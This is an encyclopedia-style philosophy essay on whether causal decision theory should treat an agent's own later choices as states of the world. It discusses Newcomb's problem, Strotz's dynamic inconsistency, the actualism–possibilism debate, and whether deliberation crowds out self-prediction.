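# Treating One's Own Future Choices as States of the World in Causal Decision Theory

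## Acts, states and choices made one after another

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the agent should take the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed its beliefs about whatever it cannot influence. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that the agent should take the option it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Richard Jeffrey set out an evidential theory in 1965. Robert Stalnaker proposed a causal alternative in a 1972 letter, Allan Gibbard and William Harper elaborated it in print in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and David Lewis soon added their own versions. Paul Weirich traces this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

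Both theories are primarily theories of a single decision. But most decisions belong to a series, and what is worth doing today often depends on what the same agent will do tomorrow. Causal decision theorists commonly hold that an agent that cannot settle tomorrow's choice today should predict it, as it would predict the weather or another person's behaviour, and do whatever is best given the prediction. Though this seems prudent, it leads the agent in some cases to pay to avoid making a later decision itself, or to lose money however the world turns out. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong in these cases.

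### A single decision

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are her *options*, the things she can settle by deciding now (many writers call them "acts"). An *outcome* is what she ends up with, such as having studied and passed, and its *utility* is a number for how much she values it. If passing adds 100 and the effort of studying subtracts 30, then studying and passing has a utility of 70, and studying and failing has a utility of −30. Her *credences* are her degrees of belief, written as probabilities.

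In CDT, a *state* is a way the world may be that the agent's present choice does not influence. Passing an exam is not a state in this sense for a student deciding whether to study, because studying makes passing more likely. Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a student who forgets this. He divides the future into passing and failing, reasons that studying is wasted effort in either case, and decides not to study.

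Tonight, the student cannot influence how passing depends on studying. She might pass either way, pass only if she studies, or fail either way. Lewis calls a state of this kind a *dependency hypothesis*, which is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present choice. With made-up credences, her decision looks like this.

| | Would pass either way (0.3) | Would pass only with study (0.5) | Would fail either way (0.2) |
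|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 70 | 70 | −30 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, states Lewis's rule exactly. With the letters changed slightly, it is to choose the option a that has the highest value of

U(a) = Σ C(k) V(a and k)

Here k ranges over the dependency hypotheses, C(k) is the agent's credence in k, and V(a and k) is the value the agent assigns to doing a when k is true. For the student, U(study) = 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × (−30) = 50 and U(don't study) = 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she should study.

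The EDT rule is nearly the same formula:

V(a) = Σ C(k given a) V(a and k)

CDT and EDT differ only in the weight they give each hypothesis. CDT uses the agent's unconditional credence in k. EDT uses her credence in k conditional on her doing a, so an option gets credit for being a *sign* that the world is a good one, whether or not it helps make the world good. The student presumably does not regard her own decision as a clue to which hypothesis is true. If so, C(k given a) equals C(k), and EDT gives the same 50 and 30. Most everyday decisions are like this. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of a 1981 essay, grants that the noncausal theory is adequate when the causal relations are right for it, as they very often are.

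A dependency hypothesis can specify only the chances of each outcome under each option, and Lewis, as Gallow explains, understood it this way. The student could replace her three columns with a single hypothesis on which she has a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.3 chance if she does not, and she would get 50 and 30 again. Skyrms preferred to describe the states as the factors that causally affect the result but that the agent cannot influence at the time of decision. Gallow proves that, given some assumptions about chance and evidence, Skyrms's states and Lewis's yield the same expected utilities. In both versions the states are defined for an agent at a particular time, which matters mainly when the agent has a second choice to make.

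### Where the two rules part

The standard case in which CDT and EDT disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagines a being with a superb record of predicting people's choices. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. It has already made its prediction, and the agent knows all of this.

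| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

Suppose the agent thinks the prediction is 99% likely to be right whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility equals dollars. By the EDT rule, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

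Under CDT, the weights on states cannot vary with the option. The content of the opaque box is a state, because nothing the agent does now will change it. Let p be the agent's credence that the box contains the million. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is worth \$1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent can choose without knowing its own credence.

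Lewis thought that taking one box amounted to "an irrational policy of managing the news". Defenders of taking one box point out that those who do so tend to leave with a million. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that an agent who finds the million in place would still have done better by taking both boxes. Some concede that a rational person who saw the problem coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition could influence the prediction, but they hold that taking one box is still the wrong act once the prediction has been made. So even in this one case, the best disposition to acquire beforehand can lead to an act that is not the best one at the time of choice.

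The result of a CDT calculation depends heavily on the choice of states. Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry redraws the table with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the columns. With credence 0.99 in "right", applying the CDT formula to those columns gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, which is the evidential verdict. But these columns are not legitimate states, because the prediction has already been made and the agent's own choice makes it right or wrong. Lewis saw that his formula gives different answers for different ways of dividing up the possibilities, so he allowed only the division into dependency hypotheses. CDT therefore needs a rule for what counts as a state, and it is not obvious whether a later choice by the same agent qualifies.

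### Trees, plans and changing one's mind

A table has one set of rows, so it can represent only one decision. Theorists represent a series of decisions with a *decision tree*. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe this contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Each *choice point* in a tree is a moment at which the agent must choose, and the branches leaving it are the agent's options. Some branches lead to further choice points, often after the agent has learned something new. A *plan* specifies what to do at every choice point. Theorists usually solve a tree by *backward induction*. They start at the last choice point, work out what the agent will choose there, and remove the branches the agent will not take. They then do the same at the choice point before it.

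Backward induction matters when an agent's preferences change over time. If they stay the same, and the agent expects them to, it can seem like a formality. *Dynamic inconsistency* is a mismatch between the plan an agent judges best beforehand and the plan it judges best when the later choices arrive. In a classic analysis, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) asks whether a person who works out today's best plan will still follow it later if their desires and means both turn out as expected. He concludes that in general they will not.

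The culprit in Strotz's model is a particular kind of impatience. A person has a fixed stock of consumption to spread over a stretch of time, and on date τ values a way of spreading it by

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) u(t) dt

where u(t) is the satisfaction had at date t and λ is a discount weight. The weight depends on t − τ, the distance between the date in question and the present. Strotz's illustration is a glass of champagne on 26 September. He may care about it because that day is his birthday, and this reason for caring stays the same as the day approaches. Or he may discount it because it is still months away, and then its weight changes, probably upward, as the months pass.

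The student can have the same trouble. Suppose it is Monday, her exam is on Wednesday, and Tuesday evening is the only time left to study. Studying has a value of −30 to her on Tuesday, but it raises her chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8, which is worth 50 to her on Wednesday. She gives full weight to what happens today, a weight of 0.5 to tomorrow and a weight of 0.4 to the day after. On Monday, she values studying on Tuesday at −30 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.4 = +5, compared with 0 for going out, so she prefers to study. On Tuesday, she values it at −30 + 50 × 0.5 = −5, so she prefers to go out. She has learned nothing in between, and she applies the same weights to the same delays on both days. Her preference changes because Tuesday is now today, so the unpleasantness of studying gets full weight.

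Strotz also identifies the pattern of impatience that avoids the problem. A person confirms every earlier plan if and only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, meaning that the person discounts all future dates at one constant rate. He calls this the harmony case. For the student, studying is then worth −30 + 50k on Tuesday and −30k + 50k² on Monday. The Monday figure is k times the Tuesday figure, so the two always have the same sign. If she is so impatient that k is below 0.6, she never plans to study, but no constant k leads her to plan to study and then change her mind.

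Many people seem not to be in the harmony case. Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, reviews psychological experiments which suggest that humans and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to a smaller one when it comes close. Her example is someone who always plans to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one more small indulgence first. Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that upbringing teaches them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

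### Naive, sophisticated and resolute

Suppose that on Monday the student can book a supervised study session for Tuesday, and that she can't get out of it once she has booked. Booking is a *binding* act, meaning that it fixes now what she will do later. It is also a nuisance on Monday, with a value of −2. Her tree has two choice points. On Monday she books or leaves Tuesday open, and if she leaves it open, then on Tuesday she studies or goes out. As she sees things on Monday, booking is worth 5 − 2 = 3, leaving Tuesday open and studying is worth 5, and leaving it open and going out is worth 0.

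A *naive* chooser follows whichever plan now looks best without asking whether she will keep to it. The naive student sees that studying without booking has the highest payoff, 5, so she skips the nuisance of booking and fully intends to study. On Tuesday she reconsiders, finds that going out is now better by 5, and goes out. Judged by her preferences on Monday, she gets 0, the worst of the three results.

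A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best act given them. The sophisticated student starts at the end of the tree. If Tuesday is open, she will go out, because she will prefer to by then, so she rules out the branch worth 5. On Monday she therefore chooses between booking, worth 3, and leaving Tuesday open, worth 0, and she books. Strotz recommends the same approach under the name of consistent planning, which means looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Where binding is possible, he thinks it rational to give something up for it. He has his nine-month salary paid out over twelve months, although he could use the interest.

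A *resolute* chooser keeps to a plan because she adopted it. The resolute student leaves Tuesday open and then studies, even though going out looks better to her on Tuesday. She gets the full 5 and never pays for the booking. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to choose in this way against one's preferences at the time.

The naive student and the sophisticated student want exactly the same things. They differ in what they expect of themselves. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, make the relation precise for problems about when to stop, such as when a gambler should leave the casino. They let a naive agent observe what it actually does, make new plans on the assumption that it will go on behaving like that, observe itself again, and so on. In a problem with T periods, its conduct matches the sophisticated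 agent's after at most T − 1 rounds. The agent's preferences stay as they were all the way through, and only its forecast of its own behaviour improves. (Their third type of agent is "pre-committed" and not resolute: it has some means of holding itself to the original plan. The student would be in that position if booking cost her nothing.)

The sophisticated chooser's reasoning depends on a forecast, and a table of the kind CDT uses can easily include that forecast. Steele and Stefánsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives such a table for the oldest example in the subject. Ulysses must sail past an island of sirens whose song will make him want to stay there forever. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home, or he can sail on unbound. The rows of the table are these two options, and the columns are "later choose sirens", with probability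 1, and "later choose Ithaca", with probability 0. Strictly, the columns stand for what Ulysses will prefer once he reaches the island, and the entry assumes that he will act on that preference. The student's table has the same form.

| | If free on Tuesday, she goes out (credence 1) | If free on Tuesday, she studies (credence 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Book the session | 3 | 3 |
| Leave Tuesday open | 0 | 5 |

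In Monday's calculation, her own conduct on Tuesday is a state of the world, as the content of the opaque box was in Newcomb's problem. If a transport strike were certain to keep her from studying on Tuesday unless she had booked, the numbers would be the same and she would have the same reason to book. But she cannot end a strike by deliberating, whereas she will decide for herself what to do on Tuesday, for reasons she can already examine on Monday. When a sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choice, should she treat it exactly like any other uncertain fact?

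## When a later choice lies outside present control

The argument for treating it that way is short.

1. An option is something the agent can settle by deciding now.
2. The agent cannot settle its later choices by deciding now.
3. Whatever is neither an option nor an effect of an option belongs to the states.
4. So the agent's later choices belong to the states, and the agent should predict them.

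This argument is not quite valid. The first two premises show that later choices are not options, but later choices could still be effects of options, in which case the third premise would not apply to them. If the student tells a friend on Monday that she will study on Tuesday, and this makes her more likely to do it, her studying is partly an effect of telling the friend. The conclusion needs a further premise that the present choice does not influence the later one, which is true only in some cases. The three stated premises can also be disputed.

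### What an agent can settle now

The first premise is close to what Jeffrey and Lewis said. Jeffrey described an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. Lewis took an agent's options to be the most detailed descriptions of his present action over which he has control. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, quotes both and finds them too permissive. His example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She is able to ford it, and getting across would be best for her, but she seriously doubts that she can. If fording the creek is one of her options, its expected utility is a weighted average over the things that might happen if she fords it. The current doesn't carry her off halfway in any of them, so the calculation leaves out the danger she is worried about. He thinks it would be better to evaluate her *deciding* to ford the creek,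 or deciding to try.

Hedden sets three conditions on an option. The agent must be able to do it and must believe that it can, and any other agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same option. He argues that only decisions meet all three, so an agent's options are just the decisions it can presently make. He states the view with the evidential formula, but thinks the difference between EDT and CDT does not matter here. On this view, a student's options on Monday can include deciding to study on Tuesday, but not studying on Tuesday itself. Even that decision may be unavailable. Hedden illustrates this with Michael Bratman's account, on which people cannot decide to do something if they believe that the decision would be ineffective. On that account, a student who is sure she will go out on Tuesday cannot decide on Monday to study.

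Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies that no account of options could meet all three conditions, because what an agent can decide depends partly on the world outside its head. Suppose a guardian angel would alter a man's brain if he were about to decide to jump into a woodchipper. He cannot make that decision, though someone with exactly the same beliefs and desires but no angel could. Any agent might also have a mental duplicate who is about to be killed by a bus and has no time to decide anything. If duplicates must have the same options, nobody has any. Koon therefore drops the third condition and counts bodily movements as options as well as decisions. This looks like a serious problem for Hedden's definition, but it does little to weaken the first premise, because neither a decision nor a movement that the student can make on Monday is an act of studying on Tuesday.

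Goldman (1976), who now publishes as Holly Smith, gave an early defence of the second premise in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*. She points out that you can decide today never to read confidential letters about yourself and still change your mind later. What you decide today may cause your later restraint, just as it may cause somebody else's, but you cannot bring about either simply by deciding that it will occur. Your control over your own later acts is therefore "no more direct" than your control over other people's.

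That claim is about how direct the control is, and indirect control can still be very reliable. Most people who decide in the morning to cook dinner do cook dinner. There is also no sharp line between a single act and a series of acts. As Hedden notes, buying groceries consists of stepping out of the door, walking to the shop, putting fruit in a basket and so on. If an agent could not settle anything that requires a further choice, it could not settle on buying groceries.

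The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) distinguishes two senses of ability, which it traces to Goldman. In the wide sense, you are able to do something later if a path of acts leads to it and you will be able to take each step when you get there. In the narrow sense, you are able to do it only if you would do it if you now wanted to. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman similarly call a set of acts *securable* if you can form some intention now and would perform them all if you formed it. Cooking dinner tonight is securable for most people, but on Monday, studying on Tuesday is not securable for the student unless she books the session. The second premise is therefore true of some later acts and false of others, depending on how much the agent's present intentions determine what she later does.

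The third premise follows almost directly from Lewis's definition of a dependency hypothesis. If what an agent cares about depends partly on a later act that it neither settles nor influences now, a full dependency hypothesis has to include that act.

Some people find this incoherent because it requires them to treat the same act as inevitable when making today's choice and as open when making tomorrow's. Goldman replies with an example of two drivers, Green and White, on a collision course. When we ask what Green should do, we take it as given that White will swerve right, but when we ask what White should do, we treat swerving right as one of his options. Nobody finds this puzzling. What counts as a state depends on the agent and the time, so going out on Tuesday can be a state for the student on Monday and an option for her on Tuesday. This assumes that she can coherently assign a probability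 to one of her own choices, which some philosophers deny.

### Four relations to a later choice

The missing premise is that the present choice does not influence the later one. An agent can be related to a later choice in at least four ways, and the premise is strictly true in only one of them.

| Relation | Example | What the agent can treat as a state |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | A young man will face the same choice at 60, and make it the same way, whatever he does now | What he will choose |
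| Influence only over which choice comes up | Going to the office leads to one choice and staying at home to another | What she would choose at each choice point if she reached it |
| Influence on how likely a good choice is | The student promises a friend that she will study | How likely she would be to study with the promise, and without it |
| Binding | The student books the supervised session | What she would do on Tuesday if she had not booked |

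The young man is a Russian nobleman whom Hedden borrows from Derek Parfit. At 20 he is a fervent leftist and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He can sign a contract now that will give \$50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give \$50,000 to right-wing causes whether or not he has signed. If nothing he does at 20 will affect what he does at 60, he can treat his later gift as a state of the world and give it a column in his decision table, like the content of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

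Goldman describes a faculty member, Jones, who can go to the office or stay at home. At the office she could attend a meeting and vote for a language requirement that the college ought to adopt, or she could talk to a student who will ask her whether to seek psychiatric help. At home she could prepare her lectures or do the laundry. Nobody has told her that the language requirement is on the agenda, so if she went in, she would skip the meeting and talk to the student. She would wrongly think he was faking and discourage him from getting help he badly needs. If she stayed at home, she would prepare her lectures.

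Jones would talk to the student if she were at the office, and she would prepare her lectures if she were at home. This pair of facts is a state, because her choice this morning has no influence on it. "Jones talks to the student" is not a state, because going in would make it true and staying at home would make it false. With two choice points and two acts available at each, four such pairs of facts are possible, and an adviser unsure what Jones would do could spread credence over them. The column "would pass only with study" in the exam table describes the same kind of state.

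A promise can change how someone would make the same later choice. Suppose the student thinks she would be 60% likely to study on Tuesday if she had promised a friend, and 10% likely otherwise. If she heads her columns "studies" and "goes out", and gives each column the same weight whether or not she promises, promising will look pointless, as studying did when the columns were passing and failing. Her states have to specify how likely she is to study under each option, and the increase from 10% to 60% counts as an effect of promising. If a resolution affects her later choice, it does so in the same way. Goldman notes that decisions, though they are not actions, are presumably under voluntary control and have causal effects, so she proposes assessing them as well.

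Once the student has bound herself by booking, she can predict only what she would do if she were free. The advice to "treat your later choices as states" is therefore imprecise. A causal decision theorist should include in the states whatever facts about later choices the present choice does not influence, and count the rest as effects. The facts included in the states are often a conditional or a set of chances.

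### One's later self as another person

If the student cannot control on Monday what she does on Tuesday, her later choice seems to have the same standing in her reasoning as a friend's choice would. Hedden made this a general principle in a later book, *Reasons without Persons* (2015; reviewed in Lenman 2017, *Reasons without Humans*). The book defends *time-slice rationality*, where a time-slice is a person at one moment. Its first central claim is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. Its second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in determining how you ought to be now as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

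The nobleman's two gifts would cancel out, and at both 20 and 60 he would rather keep all his money than make both. Yet each gift looks best to him when he can make it. Hedden denies that this makes him irrational. He argues that rationality governs decisions, and that a pair of acts forty years apart is not itself a decision. His motivation is a form of internalism, the view that what you rationally ought to do depends only on your present state of mind.

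Lenman makes two complaints. First, a theory of practical reason should not begin with single moments, because practical reason is about how a life goes over time. For Aristotle its goal is flourishing, a settled and enduring condition that nobody has or lacks at a moment, and for Hume it may be a life that can bear being surveyed as a whole. Second, Hedden "outsources" too much by treating stable intentions as something like a good memory, which is nice to have but not a part of rationality. Lenman imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and decisions at random and by sheer luck gets every one right. She seems to meet every requirement that Hedden thinks rationality strictly imposes, but she is surely not rational.

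Both complaints have some force against the book but less against the argument about later choices, which needs nothing as strong as time-slice rationality. Even someone who cares about her life as a whole has to decide on Monday what to do that day, and how much good it does may depend on what she does on Tuesday. The argument also doesn't require her to think of herself as a stranger. She usually has better evidence about her own future conduct than about a friend's, which affects her credences. She also usually has more ways to influence her own conduct, and this affects which of the four relations she stands in.

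### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued about choices like these since the 1970s, largely over one example. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dispute, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. The outcome depends on two choices.

| What the professor does | What the student gets |
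|---|---|
| Agrees and reviews the paper | A first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so that the student asks someone else | A second-rate job offer |
| Agrees and does not review it | No job offer |

The professor could agree and then review the paper. But if she agreed, she would freely put it off and never do it. *Actualists* hold that what she ought to do now depends on what she would do later, so she ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that it depends on what she could do later. They conclude that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts open to her.

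Possibilists and actualists can agree completely about what the professor is able to do and still disagree about which of those things are relevant options. Possibilists count everything she can do in the wide sense of ability, while most actualists count only what she can do in something like the narrow sense. Possibilists therefore in effect reject the argument's first premise. A causal decision theorist who predicts later choices is on the actualist side, but evaluates options using the professor's credences, whereas the moral debate is mostly about what she ought to do in light of all the facts, including facts she may not know.

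Goldman defended the actualist answer in 1976, before the professor example appeared in print. She argues against the attractive idea that people ought to take the first step of the best course of action available to them. For Jones, that step is going to the office, where she would do a great deal of harm. Or suppose you are choosing a birthday present for your sister, who would like a record more than a book. If you bought the record, you would become so fond of it that you would keep it, and you would have no money left for anything else, so surely you should buy the book.

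She argues that people already reason this way in other areas. They don't leave confidential records where students could read them. A woman whose doctor recommends a diaphragm sensibly chooses the Pill if she knows she will sometimes not bother to use the diaphragm. And you might advise a radical friend to turn down a job at a university whose social climate would make him conservative. It would be odd to consider everyone's foreseeable failings except your own on moral questions.

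Under her own principle, an agent should choose the act available now that would be followed by the best sequence of acts, then choose by the same rule from the acts that would then be available, and so on. By this principle, Jones ought to stay at home, prepare her lectures and write up her notes. Each instruction presupposes that she has followed the one before, so she can follow them all.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter did not insist on that kind of consistency in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), one of the debate's standard statements. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate the question of how to evaluate options from the question of which set of options to consider. If the set is agreeing and declining, the professor ought to decline. If it is the set of whole courses of action, she ought to agree and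 write the review. She cannot do both, but Jackson and Pargetter argue that she can still do everything she ought. If she did agree and write, it would be false that she would not write if she agreed, and the reason for declining would disappear.

This reply depends on there being a definite fact about what she would do. Another post on the same blog, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), considers a professor who is only overwhelmingly likely not to write. Even if she agrees and then writes the review, it remains true that she was overwhelmingly unlikely to do so, and that was the reason for declining. Hedden makes a parallel point about belief. The professor can make it false that she would not have written by writing the review, but she cannot change what she believes when she answers the invitation, and CDT uses those beliefs. If she is confident enough that she would not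 write, CDT gives only one verdict, that she should decline.

Possibilists have trouble with how badly things can go. The professor would produce the worst result by agreeing, and possibilism requires her to agree however terrible that result is. Their usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is to distinguish two obligations. Unconditionally, she ought to agree. Conditionally, given that she will not write the review, she ought to decline. Christopher Woodard tests this against a case of plain self-interest. Smith would be best off buying a plane ticket and boarding the plane, but he is afraid of flying, and if he bought the ticket he would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether Smith should buy it. Possibilists can again say that Smith unconditionally ought to buy the ticket, and ought not to given that he won't fly.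 But then the conditional verdict is the one he needs at the ticket counter, and it is the actualist's. (Intuitions about such cases are mixed, and some theorists of rational choice would have Smith choose and carry out a whole plan.)

Advice raises a similar difficulty. A friend who knows the professor well should presumably tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this and says that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. This is a fair account of the friend's position, but it doesn't help the professor much when she is advising herself, because she would have to act on advice she knows to be false.

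### Predicting one's own vices

An obvious drawback of actualism is that it seems to excuse people too easily. On this view, the professor has no obligation to help the student simply because she is the kind of person who wouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a grimmer case. If a murderer kills someone today, he will kill no one tomorrow, but otherwise he will kill ten people tomorrow. He could refrain from killing on both days, yet standard actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

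Goldman replies that people can often change their characters over time, and that her principles may require them to. A high school student who doubts the values of her conservative home town cannot change her own values just by deciding to, but she can choose a university that will change them. An agent's bad character counts as given only while she cannot change it. Goldman also evaluates the act separately from the person. Suppose a teacher knows that if she took her students' papers home to grade, she would give up and watch television. It may be right for her to take home research books instead. Her character is still weak, because a weak character consists partly in what one would do in circumstances that never arise.

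Hedden similarly thinks the appropriate criticism depends on the case. If weakness of will is irrational, a professor who declines because she really is weak-willed is irrational for lacking control over her future selves, not for declining. If she expects to be weak-willed only because she was in the past, the criticism applies to her past self. If she has no good evidence that she would procrastinate, her belief that she would is at fault. If she has good but misleading evidence, through no fault of her own, she has done nothing wrong.

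The excuse is worse if the teacher would not grade the papers because she has already decided not to. She could then use her own bad decision to justify taking the books home. Goldman responds by applying her principles to decisions too. If deciding to grade the papers would lead the teacher to grade them, she ought to decide to grade them and take them home. She should take the books only once it is too late for a new decision to make any difference.

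The same reasoning applies even more strongly to what a person is doing right now. In a 1978 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Goldman imagines a driver behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Her best option is to stay in lane and not accelerate, but in one version of the case she is going to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, it is better to accelerate, because that disrupts traffic less, and given that she won't accelerate, it is better to stay in lane. If she acts on both conclusions, she accelerates into the back of the truck. Her mistake is to take as given two things that she is deciding at that moment.

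*Securitists*, such as Douglas Portmore, conclude that an agent should hold fixed only what it cannot now secure. Suppose that a different Professor Procrastinate would agree to write the review only by deciding to make a false promise. If she instead decided now to write it, she would. She ought to agree and write, and her bad faith does not excuse her, because she controls it when she answers. The original professor would fail to write whatever she now intended, so she still ought to decline.

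This reply does not help with the murderer if tomorrow's killings really are beyond his present control, as critics of securitism emphasize. But anyone who says he should kill nobody today must accept that ten people will then die tomorrow. Goldman considers a robber who will murder a family of six unless he first murders a shopkeeper, and says she does not find it counterintuitive that he ought to kill the shopkeeper. Possibilism is also lenient toward people of bad character. Suppose an apathetic man will give to charity tomorrow only if he reads some moral philosophy tonight. If he plays video games instead, he will spend the money on more games. Possibilism permits him to play because he *could* still give tomorrow, whereas actualism implies that he should read.

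Goldman notices a further complication in the grading case. A teacher who observes that she is likely to give up on the grading may be so ashamed that she resolves to finish it, and succeeds. Goldman says that applying the principles to one's own case can be peculiarly difficult, because the attempt changes the facts about what one would do, on which the principles depend.

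## Whether an agent can put probabilities on its own choices

Goldman worried that forecasting one's own conduct can change it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn make the stronger claim that an agent deciding what to do should have no forecast of that decision at all. Levi's slogan is that *deliberation crowds out prediction*. If this is true of every choice an agent will ever make, the student cannot give a credence of 1, or any other number, to going out on Tuesday. On Monday, she could still use her later choice to label the columns of her table, but she would have no probabilities with which to weight them.

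Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, an agent choosing among several options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, the agent gives them no probabilities at all. Levi and Spohn defend the strong version. It covers only unconditional credences, so the student may be 80% confident that she will pass if she studies, even if she has no credence about whether she will study.

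### The betting argument

Levi and Spohn both start from the idea that credences guide action, so that bets reveal them. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet for \$90 that pays \$200 if it rains, her *betting rate* for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this view her credence in rain is also 0.45.

Spohn noticed that bets on one's own acts work differently from other bets. Suppose utility equals dollars, and on Tuesday evening the student values going out \$5 more than studying. If a bet that she will study costs \$10 and pays \$16, winning brings a net gain of \$6. That makes studying the better choice, so she can take the bet and study. If the bet costs \$5 and pays \$8, the gain is only \$3, and she should turn it down. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, but her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so she has no betting rate for studying. Rabinowicz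 objects that this assumes she is certain to study if she takes the \$10 bet, and such certainty conflicts with the weak thesis.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument. Suppose someone offers the student a bet that costs P dollars and pays \$10 if she goes out this evening.

1. She controls both what she does this evening and whether she bets, so she now has four options.

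| | Go out | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 − P | −5 − P |
| Refuse the bet | 0 | −5 |

2. At any price below \$10, the best of the four is to take the bet and go out. At exactly \$10, nothing is better.
3. She should therefore be willing to pay up to \$10, and her betting rate for going out is 10/10 = 1.
4. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will go out.
5. By the weak thesis, studying is then not among the options she is choosing between.
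6. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is better than another. Worse options would never count as available, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

To avoid this result, Levi concludes that she should not assign a credence to choosing either option. He does not claim that such credences would be incoherent in themselves. She could have them, but she could not use them to calculate expected values, and he sees no other use for them in deliberation.

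### How far the critics disagree

Rabinowicz rejects the third step, because the student's willingness to take the bet *and* go out does not show that she would take the bet by itself. Likewise, the driver in Goldman's tunnel had a reason to accelerate only if she was also going to change lanes. Levi replies that the student controls the combination by hypothesis, so she cannot doubt that she would carry it out. If she does doubt it, she is not in a position to choose whether to go out.

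Levi seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, and Rabinowicz eventually concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, because the offer of a bet changes how likely the agent is to take them. But he thinks this only shows that an agent can have credences without having betting rates. The fact that a bet changes the credence it is meant to measure does not prove that the agent has no credence.

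In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek questions the later steps. Someone certain that she will choose rationally may still have to deliberate to find out which option is rational. And a diner certain that she will order red wine is still able to order white. Hájek also thinks it is ordinary to have credences about one's own options. A diner who is still making up her mind can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that a shot of petrol is less likely than either. If deliberation removed these credences, she would lose them when she opened the wine list and regain them when she ordered, even though opening the list gave her no evidence to justify the change.

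Hájek grants that a deliberating agent has special authority about what it will do, but he takes this as a reason for the agent to have a credence about its choice. He also allows that facts about agency may support a weaker claim by the philosopher Huw Price, that such credences exist during deliberation but are "muted" and do not guide the decision.

The gaps in credence that bother Hájek may be harmless. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she learned something new, and she is now pacing the garden, reconsidering. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she doesn't yet have a new one. Deliberation may suspend an agent's credence about what she will choose in the same way, since it is also a process of making up one's mind.

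Spohn argues more simply, without appealing to bets, that the probability of an act plays no role in deciding whether to do it, so there is no point in attributing one to the agent. CDT's formula for U(a) does leave out the agent's credence that it will do a. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, accepts much of this in a 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price (2019) quote at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. He agrees that bets cannot measure these credences in the usual way, and that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he thinks the credences are needed to explain how deliberation leads to action. On his account, making a decision partly consists of coming to believe that one will make it, and this belief makes itself true. As the merits of each decision become clearer, the agent grows more or less confident that it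 will make that decision, until it is certain of one. Liu and Price think the remaining dispute is mostly about words, because Levi would call a growing intention what Joyce calls a growing belief.

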